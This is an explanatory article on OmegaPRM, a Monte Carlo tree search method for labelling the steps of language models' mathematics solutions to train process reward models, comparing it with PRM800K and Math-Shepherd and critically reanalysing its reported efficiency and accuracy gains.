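# OmegaPRM: labelling reasoning steps automatically with Monte Carlo tree search

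## Why reasoning steps are labelled, and how it was done before OmegaPRM

OmegaPRM is an algorithm that labels the steps of a language model's solution to a mathematics problem as right or wrong, without human annotators. Luo, Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google introduced it in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024). It finds the first wrong step by having the model finish the same solution many times from chosen points and checking how often the final answer is right. The results serve as training labels for a process reward model, a second model that scores a solution step by step.

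Language models do better at mathematics when they write out their working. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that a 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school problems dropped from 20.6% to 5.2% when they fine-tuned it to give only the final answer. But writing out the working also gives a model more chances to make mistakes, and an early mistake usually makes the later steps wrong. This is why researchers are interested in a second model that judges finished solutions. It can judge either the answer alone or each step, and judging steps requires a person or program to label them for training.

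### The problem sets, and two ways to pick an answer

Most of this research uses the same few collections of problems. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. MATH, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five difficulty levels, each with a final answer that a program can check. MATH500 is the random sample of 500 MATH test problems that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) kept for testing in *Let's Verify Step by Step* when they moved the other 4,500 into their training data.

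The language models of 2021 solved between 3% and 7% of the problems in the MATH benchmark. By December 2024, OpenAI's o1 had a nearly perfect score, according to *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026). The top score on the *MATH 500* leaderboard run by the evaluation company Vals AI was 96.4% in January 2026, and the company no longer tests new models on it. The 2021 to 2024 scores given here therefore don't reflect what current models can do, but they still allow labelling methods to be compared.

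A model that solves a problem only some of the time can try it repeatedly, but we then need a way to choose among its answers. Majority voting takes the most frequent final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues proposed it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They expected correct lines of reasoning to agree on an answer more often than faulty ones. If the m sampled answers are a₁, …, aₘ, the method returns the answer a that maximises the count Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]. With 40 samples per problem, majority voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, with no further training.

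In best-of-N, the model writes N solutions, a reward model scores each one, and the highest-scoring solution becomes the answer. Cobbe and colleagues mostly used N = 100. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier as the reward model, accuracy rose up to about 400 samples and then began to fall, probably because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that happen to get high scores. The method's results therefore depend on the quality of the reward model, which in turn depends on its training data.

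### Scoring the answer and scoring the steps

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from final answers alone. A program samples solutions, compares each final answer with the known one and labels the whole solution 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. The ORM then learns to predict that label. Nobody has to read the solutions, so the data is easy to produce, but a solution with faulty reasoning can still be labelled 1. For example, suppose a question asks what fraction of a class walks to school if 16 of its 64 pupils do.

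1. The fraction is 16/64.
2. Cross out the 6 above and the 6 below, which leaves 1/4.
3. The answer is 1/4.

The answer is correct, so the ORM's training label is 1. Step 2 is still invalid, since the same move would turn 16/62 into 1/2, when the true value is 8/31. An ORM trained on many such solutions learns to give high scores to solutions that use the trick.

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, given the question and the steps before it. For the solution above, its training labels would be 1 for step 1 and 0 for step 2. Choosing among whole solutions requires a single score for each one. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, which gives the model's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. For example, step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.162. Other researchers use the lowest step score, here 0.2.

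Step labels also carry more information about failed solutions, because they show where the mistake is. On hard problems most sampled solutions contain a mistake somewhere, so a label of "wrong" for the whole solution provides very little information, and the reward model has to infer which step was at fault.

This advantage took a while to show up in accuracy. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared the two kinds of reward model on GSM8K. When each picked among 96 samples from the same fine-tuned model, the final-answer error rates were nearly the same, 14.8% with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM. Trace error, the share of correct-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step, was 4.4% with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM, a gap smaller than the disagreement among annotators. Oddly, the ORM's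 predictions agreed better with human step labels than with the outcome labels it had trained on, though Uesato and colleagues warned that this might be specific to GSM8K.

The risk was clearer in a model given only five worked solutions, in its prompt, and then trained by reinforcement learning on final answers. Even after an ORM chose among its samples, its trace error was 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for the best model with process feedback.

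Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that the PRM outperformed the ORM on harder problems and with far more labels. They fine-tuned both kinds of reward model from GPT-4. Best-of-N selection with the PRM solved 78.2% of MATH500, and its lead over both the ORM and majority voting grew with N. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the models could not have seen in training, the PRM reached 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

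That comparison was not quite fair, since the ORM and the PRM had trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it with smaller models and identical data, using their large PRM in place of human labellers. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every data size they tried. They attribute the earlier tie to scale, arguing that a small number of step labels works about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and that step labels do better only as their number grows.

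OpenAI's announcement of this work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), also argued for step labels on safety grounds, because they reward a model for reasoning that people have approved, whereas outcome labels can reward any reasoning that ends in the right answer.

### Labels from people

Uesato and colleagues had asked annotators to mark the first step with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a move that the solver would have to undo before reaching the correct solution. Every step before the marked one counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

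The dataset behind the OpenAI results, PRM800K, is about eighty times larger. Lightman and colleagues had a GPT-4 model write solutions to MATH problems with one step per line, and labellers rated each step positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct and makes progress, while a neutral one is correct and easy to verify but gets no closer to the solution. The labellers could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, which might have biased them towards one route.

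Labellers worked in two phases. In the first, they rated several alternative continuations at each step and could write their own step when all the alternatives were bad. This was slow and repetitive, and it supplied only about 40,000 labels, or about 5% of the total. In the second phase, the model wrote complete solutions in advance, and labellers stopped rating each solution at the first negative step. To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers' ratings on at least 75% of 30 screening questions.

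In the second phase, the researchers also selected which solutions people labelled. In each of ten rounds, they sampled many solutions per problem, ranked them with their best PRM so far, and gave labellers the highest-scoring ones with a wrong final answer. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions, so labelling them improved it more than labelling obvious mistakes would have. The researchers then retrained the PRM before the next round. In a simulation with smaller models, they estimated that a label selected this way was as useful as about 2.6 ordinary ones. Only 13.2% of the second-phase solutions end in a correct answer, but 74.1% of the labelled steps are correct because failed solutions usually start well.

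The labellers produced 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. About 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remain without the quality-control items and the steps that labellers could not finish.

Lightman and colleagues had labellers stop at the first error, partly to make outcome labels and step labels easier to compare. Under this rule, both kinds of label carry the same information about a correct solution, and step labels add only the location of the first mistake in a wrong one. The rule also limits the human work, because without a known answer to check against, labellers already have to look for the first mistake to judge a whole solution. For automated labelling, it reduces the task to finding one position in each solution.

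### Labels from rollouts

Trained people had to read solutions to competition mathematics problems line by line to label PRM800K, and the labels describe only one model's solutions. *Math-Shepherd* (Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues, December 2023) replaced the human labellers with sampling. It defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, which a program can estimate as follows.

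1. Take a prefix: the question together with the first steps of a solution, up to the step in question.
2. Let a language model complete the prefix several times, each time running on to a final answer. Each completion is a rollout. Math-Shepherd uses eight.
3. Compare the final answers with the known correct answer.
4. Turn the comparison into a label for the last step of the prefix.

The share of successful rollouts is the Monte Carlo estimate of the prefix s:

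MC(s) = (rollouts from s that end in the correct answer) / (all rollouts from s)

If two of three rollouts succeed, MC(s) = 2/3 ≈ 0.67. The soft label is this number itself. The hard label asks only whether any rollout succeeded:

- soft label: y = MC(s)
- hard label: y = 1 if MC(s) > 0, and y = 0 if MC(s) = 0

With two successes out of three, the soft label is 0.67 and the hard label is 1. An invented five-step solution with eight rollouts per step shows how the two labels vary from step to step.

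| Prefix ends after | Successful rollouts | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Step 2 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Step 3 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Step 4 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 5 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Both columns place the first error at step 4. The hard label assumes that if the model can reach the right answer from a given step even once, nothing up to that point has made the answer unreachable. The soft label keeps more of the evidence, but step 3 may have a low score either because it is dubious or because it is sound and the rest of the problem is difficult for this model.

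Neither label directly shows whether a step is true. In the school example, this procedure would label crossing out the sixes 1, because every rollout that starts from "1/4" is likely to end there. The more often this happens, the less trustworthy the labels are.

Peiyi Wang and colleagues trained models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on the GSM8K and MATH training sets, sampled 15 solutions per problem from each model and removed duplicates. They used a third model, LLemma-7B, to generate the rollouts. This produced about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH, several times the size of PRM800K. They trained their PRM on the hard labels, mainly for convenience, because a language model can learn a yes-or-no label as a choice between two tokens, with no change to its design. In their tests, soft labels produced a verifier of about the same quality.

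Zihan Wang, Yunxuan Li and colleagues independently developed the same procedure in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) and called it MiPS, for model-induced process supervision. Two of them, Liangchen Luo and Yunxuan Li, later worked on OmegaPRM. In MiPS, the same model writes the solutions and completes the prefixes, and the PRM trains on soft labels.

Whether soft or hard labels worked better depended on how the step scores were combined. With three 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K, soft labels did best when the highest step score was used for the whole solution (54.7%, 72.4% and 80.3%). When the lowest was used, they did worse than hard labels (51.2%, 70.1% and 77.8%, against 52.4%, 70.8% and 79.2%). Zihan Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise, because an imperfect model fails to reach the right answer from many correct prefixes, so a low score is weaker evidence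 of a mistake than it would be in human-labelled data.

### The price of checking every step

Math-Shepherd and MiPS both sample rollouts at every step of a solution. With k rollouts at each of M steps, labelling one solution takes kM completions. In the MiPS experiments, the average solution had 4.5 steps on GSM8K and 11 on MATH, so eight rollouts per step would take 36 and 88 completions. If Math-Shepherd's 270,000 MATH solutions were about as long, labelling them took roughly 24 million completions. Peiyi Wang and colleagues listed this computing cost among the limitations of their method, but maintained that it was far below the cost of human annotation.

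Much of the work is also unnecessary. Under the first-error rule, training a PRM doesn't require labels after the first mistake, so the eight rollouts from step 5 in the table above are wasted. The program also discards the rollouts after counting the successes at each step, although each is a complete new solution that might contain another instructive mistake. Luo and colleagues addressed both problems by using a binary search to find the first error and a tree to store the rollouts for reuse.

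## How OmegaPRM finds the first wrong step and reuses its samples

OmegaPRM starts from a solution with a wrong final answer, so the solution contains at least one error. OmegaPRM finds the first error by binary search, which halves the range of possible positions with each test. Luo and colleagues used k = 8 rollouts per test.

1. Cut the solution at its midpoint and sample eight rollouts from the prefix that ends there.
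2. If at least one rollout reaches the correct answer, accept the prefix and look for the error in the right half.
3. If all eight fail, look for the error in the left half.
4. Keep halving the remaining part until it is short enough to count as one step.

Luo and colleagues illustrate this with an eight-step solution.

| Prefix ends after | Monte Carlo estimate | Where the first error must be |
|---|---|---|
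| Step 4 | 0.25 | Steps 5 to 8 |
| Step 6 | 0.5 | Step 7 or 8 |
| Step 7 | 0 | Step 7 |

The policy can still reach the right answer after step 6 but not after step 7, so step 7 is the first error. The search takes 24 rollouts (three tests of eight each), while brute force takes 64 (eight at each of the eight steps). The gap widens as solutions get longer, because the search needs only about log₂ M tests for M steps. A 16-step solution takes 32 rollouts instead of 128, and a 32-step solution takes 40 instead of 256.

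The search assumes that the estimate is positive for every prefix that ends before the first error and zero for every prefix that includes it. The estimates don't have to fall steadily. In the example, the estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.5 between steps 4 and 6, perhaps because steps 5 and 6 complete a difficult part of the problem. But a positive estimate at step 6 has to mean that steps 1 to 5 are correct too, since the search never tests most of them. Luo and colleagues express this condition as an absence of false positives and false negatives, meaning that the policy never recovers from a wrong step and never fails all eight times from a correct one. Real models do both, so the search can misidentify the first error.

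Even with a perfect test, the assumption holds only for some kinds of solution. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls the underlying property the monotonicity of prefix correctness. It holds when each step only adds to the argument, because an error then stays in every later prefix. If the solver retracts an earlier conclusion, the property can fail, since a later prefix may be sound even though an earlier one was not. For such solutions, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* proposes rewriting each prefix without the backtracking before scoring it. OmegaPRM doesn't do this, so it suits solutions without backtracking.

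### Where one step ends and the next begins

The steps in the example are already numbered, but OmegaPRM can also work on a solution with no marked steps. Earlier datasets split solutions by rule, for instance at every line break. Luo and colleagues let any run of consecutive tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes) count as a step, so a split can fall in the middle of a sentence or an equation. They had noticed that many steps in Math-Shepherd were not very coherent, and hypothesised that a PRM doesn't need solutions to be split at meaningful points.

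The search stops halving once the remaining piece is shorter than one-sixteenth of the average solution length. Luo and colleagues aimed for about 16 pieces because most solutions in PRM800K and Math-Shepherd have fewer than 20 steps. If the average solution were 320 tokens long, the threshold would be 20 tokens. A solution of average length would need about four tests, and one twice as long would need about five.

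The resulting steps have a similar length distribution to those in the rule-based datasets, but this doesn't show that a PRM learns as well from a step that breaks off mid-sentence as from a complete one.

### Keeping the rollouts in a tree

In the example, 18 of the 24 rollouts end in a wrong answer: six from step 4, four from step 6 and all eight from step 7. The eight from step 7 have no further use, because their first error is the one the search has just found. The other ten branch from prefixes that the policy can complete correctly, so under the same assumption each contains a new error after the branching point. OmegaPRM keeps these ten and searches them later, so it doesn't have to sample a new solution for each search.

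OmegaPRM stores its samples in a tree, with one tree per question. The root is the question alone, and every other node, or state, is a prefix. Each node holds all the rollouts sampled from its prefix, the Monte Carlo estimate MC(s), a visit count N(s) and a score Q(s, r) for each rollout r. An edge joins a prefix to a longer one and represents the steps between them. The example search adds the path from the question to step 4, then to step 6, then to step 7. The first edge covers steps 1 to 4 and the second covers steps 5 and 6, and both count as correct. The third covers only step 7 and counts as wrong.

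The algorithm grows the tree in repeated rounds of three stages. In the select stage, it takes one rollout from a pool of candidates, all from states whose estimate lies strictly between 0 and 1. The pool excludes states at 0, where the prefix already contains the error, and states at 1, where no rollout has gone wrong. In the search stage, the algorithm runs the binary search on the chosen rollout, adds the tested positions up to the first error to the tree as new states, and puts new candidates into the pool. In the maintain stage, it adds 1 to the visit count of the state it selected from and updates the estimates and scores for the new rollouts. In *OpenR*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024) built an open-source version of this procedure and used it to produce MATH-APS, a dataset of labelled MATH solutions.

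Luo and colleagues adapted the method from AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, which uses Monte Carlo tree search. This technique explores a tree of possible moves and uses the results so far to decide where to look next. A Go position has at most 361 possible moves, but a language model can continue a prefix in an unlimited number of ways, so OmegaPRM treats the k sampled rollouts as the available moves.

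AlphaGo starts at the root and chooses one move after another until it reaches a leaf, then passes the result back up through every position on the path. OmegaPRM instead picks a rollout directly from the pool, wherever in the tree that rollout starts, and doesn't need to pass results back to the root. It can use binary search because a language model can complete a solution with little extra computation, which gives the algorithm a full solution to divide in half.

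OmegaPRM builds its trees only to make training data, and the trained system answers new questions without them. AlphaGo, by contrast, searches during a game to choose its next move.

### Choosing which rollout to search next

The pool soon holds far more rollouts than the algorithm can search. It picks the one with the highest sum Q(s, r) + U(s), where

Q(s, r) = α^(1 − MC(s)) · β^(len(r)/L)

U(s) = c · √(Σᵢ N(sᵢ)) / (1 + N(s))

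Here len(r) is the length of the rollout in tokens, and the sum under the square root is the total number of visits to all states. Luo and colleagues set α = 0.5, β = 0.9, L = 500 and c = 0.125.

Q is higher for wrong answers from states where more rollouts succeed. Its first factor rises from about 0.5, when hardly any rollout from the state succeeds, to almost 1, when nearly all do. The second factor multiplies the score by 0.9 for every 500 tokens in the rollout, so a rollout must be very long for its length to outweigh a high estimated success rate.

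OmegaPRM prefers wrong rollouts from points with high estimates because a high estimate means the policy usually solves the problem from that point. A wrong rollout from there contains a mistake that the policy should have been able to avoid, and Luo and colleagues expected a PRM that can detect such mistakes to be more useful for correcting the policy. They took the idea from PRM800K's selection of persuasive wrong answers, but OmegaPRM uses only the Monte Carlo estimates it has already computed, without an earlier PRM.

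If the algorithm used Q alone, it would keep returning to the same few states. U adds a bonus for states that the algorithm has rarely selected from, and the bonus shrinks with each visit. Suppose the states in a tree have nine visits in total, and two rollouts are candidates for the next search.

| Rollout | MC(s) | Length | Visits to its state | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 500 tokens | 2 | 0.757 | 0.125 | 0.882 |
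| B | 0.25 | 250 tokens | 0 | 0.564 | 0.375 | 0.939 |

The algorithm chooses B, even though A comes from a much more promising state, because it has never searched from B's state. B's state now has one visit, and the total number of visits rises to ten. Another 250-token rollout from B's state would score 0.564 + 0.198 = 0.762, while A scores 0.757 + 0.132 = 0.889, so the algorithm chooses A next.

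These settings and the number of rollouts per test stay fixed throughout the run. Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) consider this wasteful in *From Static to Dynamic*. Their method keeps the formula for Q but gives more weight to exploration early on and to Q later. It also varies the number of rollouts, using about 7 for states with an estimate below 0.2 or above 0.8 and 20 for those between 0.4 and 0.6, where an estimate from a few samples is least precise. The extra rollouts make soft labels more accurate, but they would help OmegaPRM's binary search less. The search depends only on whether any rollout succeeds, and a state with an estimate near 0.5 rarely produces eight failures in a row.

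Before building any trees, Luo and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each of the 12,000 MATH training questions and dropped the questions that the policy solved every time or never. Questions it always solves provide no wrong answers to search, and questions it never solves would make even correct prefixes look wrong. The tree for each remaining question grows until it has been searched 100 times or the pool is empty.

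### How much the method saves

Luo and colleagues compared OmegaPRM with the brute-force method, giving each the same amount of computing. Brute force produced 200,000 data points. OmegaPRM produced 15 million, 75 times as many, and the researchers kept 1.5 million of these for training. They don't say how much of the gain came from binary search and how much from reusing rollouts, or how they counted a data point.

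How data points are counted matters a great deal, as simple arithmetic not in the paper suggests. For a solution with 16 pieces, binary search takes 32 rollouts instead of 128, a fourfold saving. A solution would need about 700 pieces for this saving alone to reach a factor of 75. Each estimate still takes k rollouts, so if one data point is one estimate, binary search produces no more data points per rollout than brute force, although it wastes fewer rollouts on steps after the first error.

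Reusing rollouts doesn't fully explain the gap either. It avoids sampling a new solution to search, but that saves only one completion, while the search itself takes about 32. Rollouts from late in a solution are also shorter, which saves some tokens, but hardly enough to explain the rest of the gap.

The limit on searches provides another check on the figure of 15 million data points. At 100 searches for each of 12,000 questions, there were at most 1.2 million searches, and fewer if we exclude the questions the filter removed. If the efficiency test used the same questions and limit, each search must have produced at least 12.5 data points on average. But a search over 16 pieces makes only about four estimates and adds at most about four edges to the tree.

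The total must therefore include something else, possibly inferred labels. If the estimate at step 6 is positive, the assumption behind the search implies that steps 1 to 5 are also correct, so a single search can label many steps it never tested. Alternatively, the total may count each rollout separately. In both cases, the factor of 75 describes how many labels the method records for a given amount of computing, and is a much weaker guide to how quickly it finds errors.

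Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, measured the effect of binary search alone. They located the first error in the same 800 wrong solutions by checking steps in order and by binary search, with 48 rollouts per estimate. Solutions in their dataset average ten steps. Checking in order took 4,204 estimates, or about 5.3 per solution, and binary search took 2,620, or about 3.3. Binary search used 36% fewer rollouts and generated 45% fewer tokens, so it was less than twice as efficient as checking in order.

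Their step-by-step search was a stronger competitor than the brute force of Math-Shepherd and MiPS. It used 5.3 estimates for a ten-step solution, so it evidently stopped at the first error, whereas brute force continues to the last step. Such a search can beat binary search when the error comes early. For example, it finds an error at step 2 of 16 with two estimates, while binary search needs four. Sun and colleagues found that errors tend to come earlier in harder problems, and they moved the starting point of their binary search accordingly. This reduced the number of estimates only slightly, to 2,539. They saved far more by sampling fewer rollouts on easy problems, which cut the total from about 134,000 to 70,000.

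A later use of OmegaPRM gives a rough idea of how many labels the full method yields. *MM-PRM* (2025) applied it to 10,000 school mathematics problems with pictures, using the same exploration constant of 0.125 and a limit of 200 searches or 1,000 rollouts per problem. This produced about 747,000 step labels, or 75 per problem. If every problem had used all 1,000 rollouts, each label would have taken about 13, compared with eight in Math-Shepherd. The actual number may be lower, since some problems may not have reached the limit. But if the method needed only one seventy-fifth as many rollouts per label as Math-Shepherd, those 75 labels would have taken about eight rollouts per problem, which is enough for only a single estimate.

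## The trained reward model and its results against PRM800K and Math-Shepherd

To train the PRM, Luo and colleagues turned the edges of the finished trees into examples. Each single-step edge gives one example, consisting of the question, the solution so far, the new step, and a label based on the Monte Carlo estimate at the end of the edge. In the eight-step solution with its first error at step 7, the edge from step 6 to step 7 gives an example labelled 0. The two earlier edges cover several steps each, and Luo and colleagues don't explain whether these also give examples.

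### Three training objectives

The researchers tried soft labels, hard labels and pairwise comparison. Soft and hard labels use the same cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σᵢ [ŷᵢ log yᵢ + (1 − ŷᵢ) log(1 − yᵢ)]

Here yᵢ is the PRM's score for step i and ŷᵢ is the label. The loss is lowest when the score equals the average label of similar steps. With soft labels, the PRM therefore learns to predict the policy's success rate from that point. With hard labels, it learns to predict the chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)⁸ for a success rate of p. This chance is 57% when p is 10% and 90% when p is 25%, so hard labels remove most of the difference between prefixes with low and high success rates.

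Pairwise comparison uses two different next steps from the same prefix. The PRM scores both, and the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for preferences, converts the scores into a probability that one step is better than the other. Training moves this probability towards a target. If both steps have positive estimates, p and q, the target comes from imagining one rollout from each. A step wins if its rollout succeeds and the other fails, and a tie counts as half a win for each:

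P(first step preferred) = p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½(1 + p − q)

For estimates of 0.75 and 0.25, the target is 0.75.

The PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 64.2% for pairwise comparison and 63.3% for hard labels, so Luo and colleagues used soft labels for their main results. The test may have put pairwise comparison at a disadvantage, because that method teaches a PRM which of two steps is better, while classifying a single step requires a fixed boundary between right and wrong.

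The paper describes the test set only as small and based on MATH test problems. It doesn't state how many steps the set contains, what share of them are correct, or whether people or rollouts labelled them. If the labels came from rollouts, the 70.1% score measures how well the PRM predicts the policy's success rather than how well it spots mistakes. In the second phase of PRM800K, 74.1% of the labelled steps are correct. On a test set with the same share, a program that approved every step would score 74.1%, higher than all three PRMs.

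*MM-PRM*, which applied OmegaPRM to problems with pictures, provides separate evidence for soft labels. On 500 school problems, a PRM chose among 16 solutions by their average step score. It chose a correct solution 43.0% of the time after training on soft labels and 34.4% after training on hard labels, compared with 33.9% for a random choice. The gap almost disappeared when the PRM judged each solution by its lowest step score (37.4% against 36.8%). Peiyi Wang and colleagues, who also used the lowest step score, had found no substantial difference between the two kinds of label.

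### Weighted majority voting

Luo and colleagues tested their PRM with weighted majority voting, which gives each solution a vote equal to its score. The score is the product of the step scores, and the method returns the answer a that maximises

Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a] · PRM(Sᵢ)

where Sᵢ is the i-th solution and aᵢ is its final answer. Suppose a policy writes five solutions to a problem whose correct answer is 12.

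| Solution | Final answer | Step scores | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.100 |
| B | 18 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.108 |
| C | 18 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.729 |
| D | 12 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.648 |
| E | 12 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.504 |

Plain majority voting returns 18 by three votes to two. Best-of-N also returns 18, because C has the highest single score. In the weighted vote, 18 gets 0.937 and 12 gets 1.152, so the correct answer, 12, wins even though the PRM scored C too high.

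A weak reward model does limited harm in weighted voting. If a PRM gave every solution the same score, weighted voting would reduce to majority voting, while best-of-N would pick a solution at random. Differences between PRMs may therefore look smaller in weighted voting than in best-of-N, and Luo and colleagues give no best-of-N results.

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether combining a PRM with voting helps. Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable improvement. Peiyi Wang and colleagues found that it helped on MATH but hurt on GSM8K. With 256 solutions from the open model DeepSeek-67B, weighted voting scored 48.1% on MATH500, compared with 47.0% for best-of-N, but on GSM8K it scored 92.5%, compared with 93.3% for best-of-N. Wang and colleagues suggested that voting can lower accuracy when the reward model is already strong enough for the task.

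Luo and colleagues multiplied the step scores because Lightman and colleagues, using a PRM trained on human labels, had found little difference between scoring a solution by the product and by the lowest step score. A PRM trained on soft labels estimates the chance of success, so on a hard problem it may give low scores to several correct steps in a row. Multiplying those scores counts the same difficulty several times. Some of this effect cancels out because the candidate solutions are all for the same problem, but solutions with more steps still tend to get lower products.

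### Results on MATH500 and GSM8K

Luo and colleagues tested two Google models as policies. They fine-tuned Gemini Pro on mathematics, and used the open-weight Gemma 2 27B without fine-tuning, with four worked examples in its prompt. To separate the effect of the labelling method from that of the model that wrote the solutions, they also ran Math-Shepherd's brute-force method with Gemini Pro. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with 64 solutions per problem.

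| Problems and policy | Majority voting, no PRM | PRM trained on public Math-Shepherd data | PRM trained on Google's own Math-Shepherd run | PRM trained on PRM800K | PRM trained on OmegaPRM data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Gemini Pro | 67.2 | 67.2 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| MATH500, Gemma 2 27B | 54.7 | 57.4 | 55.2 | 57.2 | 58.2 |
| GSM8K, Gemini Pro | 92.7 | 92.7 | 91.8 | 92.9 | 93.6 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 2 27B | 90.6 | 90.5 | 91.4 | 91.7 | 92.2 |

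OmegaPRM has the highest score in every row. These scores are now history, since the best models have passed 96% on MATH500.

According to Luo and colleagues, almost all the PRMs beat majority voting when there were few solutions to choose from, but only OmegaPRM stayed clearly ahead as the number grew. This fits the results for Gemini Pro better than those for Gemma 2. With 64 solutions from Gemma 2, the PRMs trained on the public Math-Shepherd data and on PRM800K still beat majority voting on MATH500, by 2.7 and 2.5 points respectively.

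The paper's headline result is that Gemini Pro's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 51% to 69.4%, a relative improvement of 36%, though most of that gain is possible without a reward model.

| Policy on MATH500 | One attempt | Majority voting | Weighted voting with OmegaPRM | Gain from majority voting | Further gain from the PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 51% | 67.2% | 69.4% | 16.2 points | 2.2 points |
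| Gemma 2 27B | 42.3% | 54.7% | 58.2% | 12.4 points | 3.5 points |

Majority voting accounts for 88% of Gemini Pro's gain and 78% of Gemma 2's. On GSM8K, the PRM added 0.9 points for Gemini Pro and 1.6 for Gemma 2.

*Rewarding Progress* (2024), published four months after OmegaPRM, described the gains from automatically labelled PRMs as limited so far. It proposed rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of success, estimated from rollouts by a model other than the policy. If the estimate is 0.5 before a step and 0 after it, the reward is −0.5. With this reward, a sound step in a hard problem would no longer score badly just because success was unlikely from the start. Search with these rewards was over 8% more accurate than search with ORMs.

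### Could the lead be chance?

On MATH500, OmegaPRM leads PRM800K by 1.8 points (9 of 500 problems) with Gemini Pro and by 1.0 point (5 problems) with Gemma 2. With Gemma 2, it leads the public Math-Shepherd data by only 4 problems.

A score of 68% on 500 problems has a standard error of √(0.68 × 0.32 / 500), or about 2.1 points. This exaggerates the uncertainty in the comparison, because both PRMs were tested on the same problems and probably agree on most of them. The uncertainty depends on how many problems they disagree on, which Luo and colleagues don't report. With Gemini Pro, OmegaPRM might have got 13 problems right that PRM800K got wrong, and 4 wrong that PRM800K got right. If the two were equally good, a gap of at least nine in either direction would then occur about one time in 20. With a split of 29 to 20, a gap that large would occur about one time in four. For Gemma 2, even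 the most favourable split, 5 to 0, would occur by chance about one time in 16, which misses the usual threshold of one in 20.

The paper's plot of accuracy against the number of solutions shows how much the results varied across many smaller sets drawn from the 128 solutions that Luo and colleagues generated per problem. This captures only part of the variation due to which solutions enter the vote, because two random sets of 64 from the same 128 share about half their solutions. The plot doesn't show how much the results depend on the choice of test problems, or how much they would change if the researchers retrained the PRM with a different random seed or a different sample of the 15 million data points. They also had few other MATH problems to test on, because they followed PRM800K in using the other 4,500 test problems for training.

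OmegaPRM's first place in all four rows of the table is better evidence than its lead in any single row. If the four PRMs were equally good and the rows were independent, the probability of this result would be 1 in 256. The actual probability is higher because both policies answered the same problems, so the rows are not independent.

### Other differences between the datasets

Even a solid lead over PRM800K wouldn't show that OmegaPRM's labels are more accurate than human ones, because the datasets differ in several ways.

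| Training data | Who wrote the solutions | Amount | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | A GPT-4 model | About 800,000 step labels | Human |
| Math-Shepherd, public data | Open models with 7 and 13 billion parameters | About 440,000 solutions | Hard |
| Math-Shepherd method, Google's own run | Gemini Pro | Probably 200,000 data points | Not stated |
| OmegaPRM | Gemini Pro | 1.5 million data points | Soft |

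A PRM may do worse on solutions unlike those it was trained on. OpenAI's PRM, trained on PRM800K, clearly beat majority voting when a GPT-4 model wrote both the labelled solutions and the test solutions. For Gemini Pro on MATH500, a PRM trained on PRM800K beat majority voting by only 0.4 points. OpenAI had also built its PRM from GPT-4, which may also explain some of the difference. Peiyi Wang and colleagues saw a similar drop in one experiment. Their PRM beat majority voting on MATH500 by 2.2 points when it chose among solutions from the open model Mistral-7B. After they improved Mistral-7B with reinforcement learning, the same PRM did 1.2 points worse than majority voting. They concluded that the PRM was no longer good enough to judge the stronger model.

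Google's own Math-Shepherd run controls for this difference, since Gemini Pro wrote the solutions for both datasets. It did no better than majority voting with Gemini Pro on MATH500 and 0.9 points worse on GSM8K. Training on the policy's own solutions is therefore not enough to produce OmegaPRM's lead.

The run doesn't control for the amount of data. If it used the 200,000 data points from the efficiency test, OmegaPRM's PRM trained on 7.5 times as many. The run also doesn't separate the effects of how OmegaPRM splits solutions into steps and which rollouts it chooses to search. Training a PRM on only 200,000 OmegaPRM data points would have shown whether each one is more useful than a brute-force label, but Luo and colleagues don't report that test. For someone with a fixed computing budget, the larger dataset is itself an advantage of the method.

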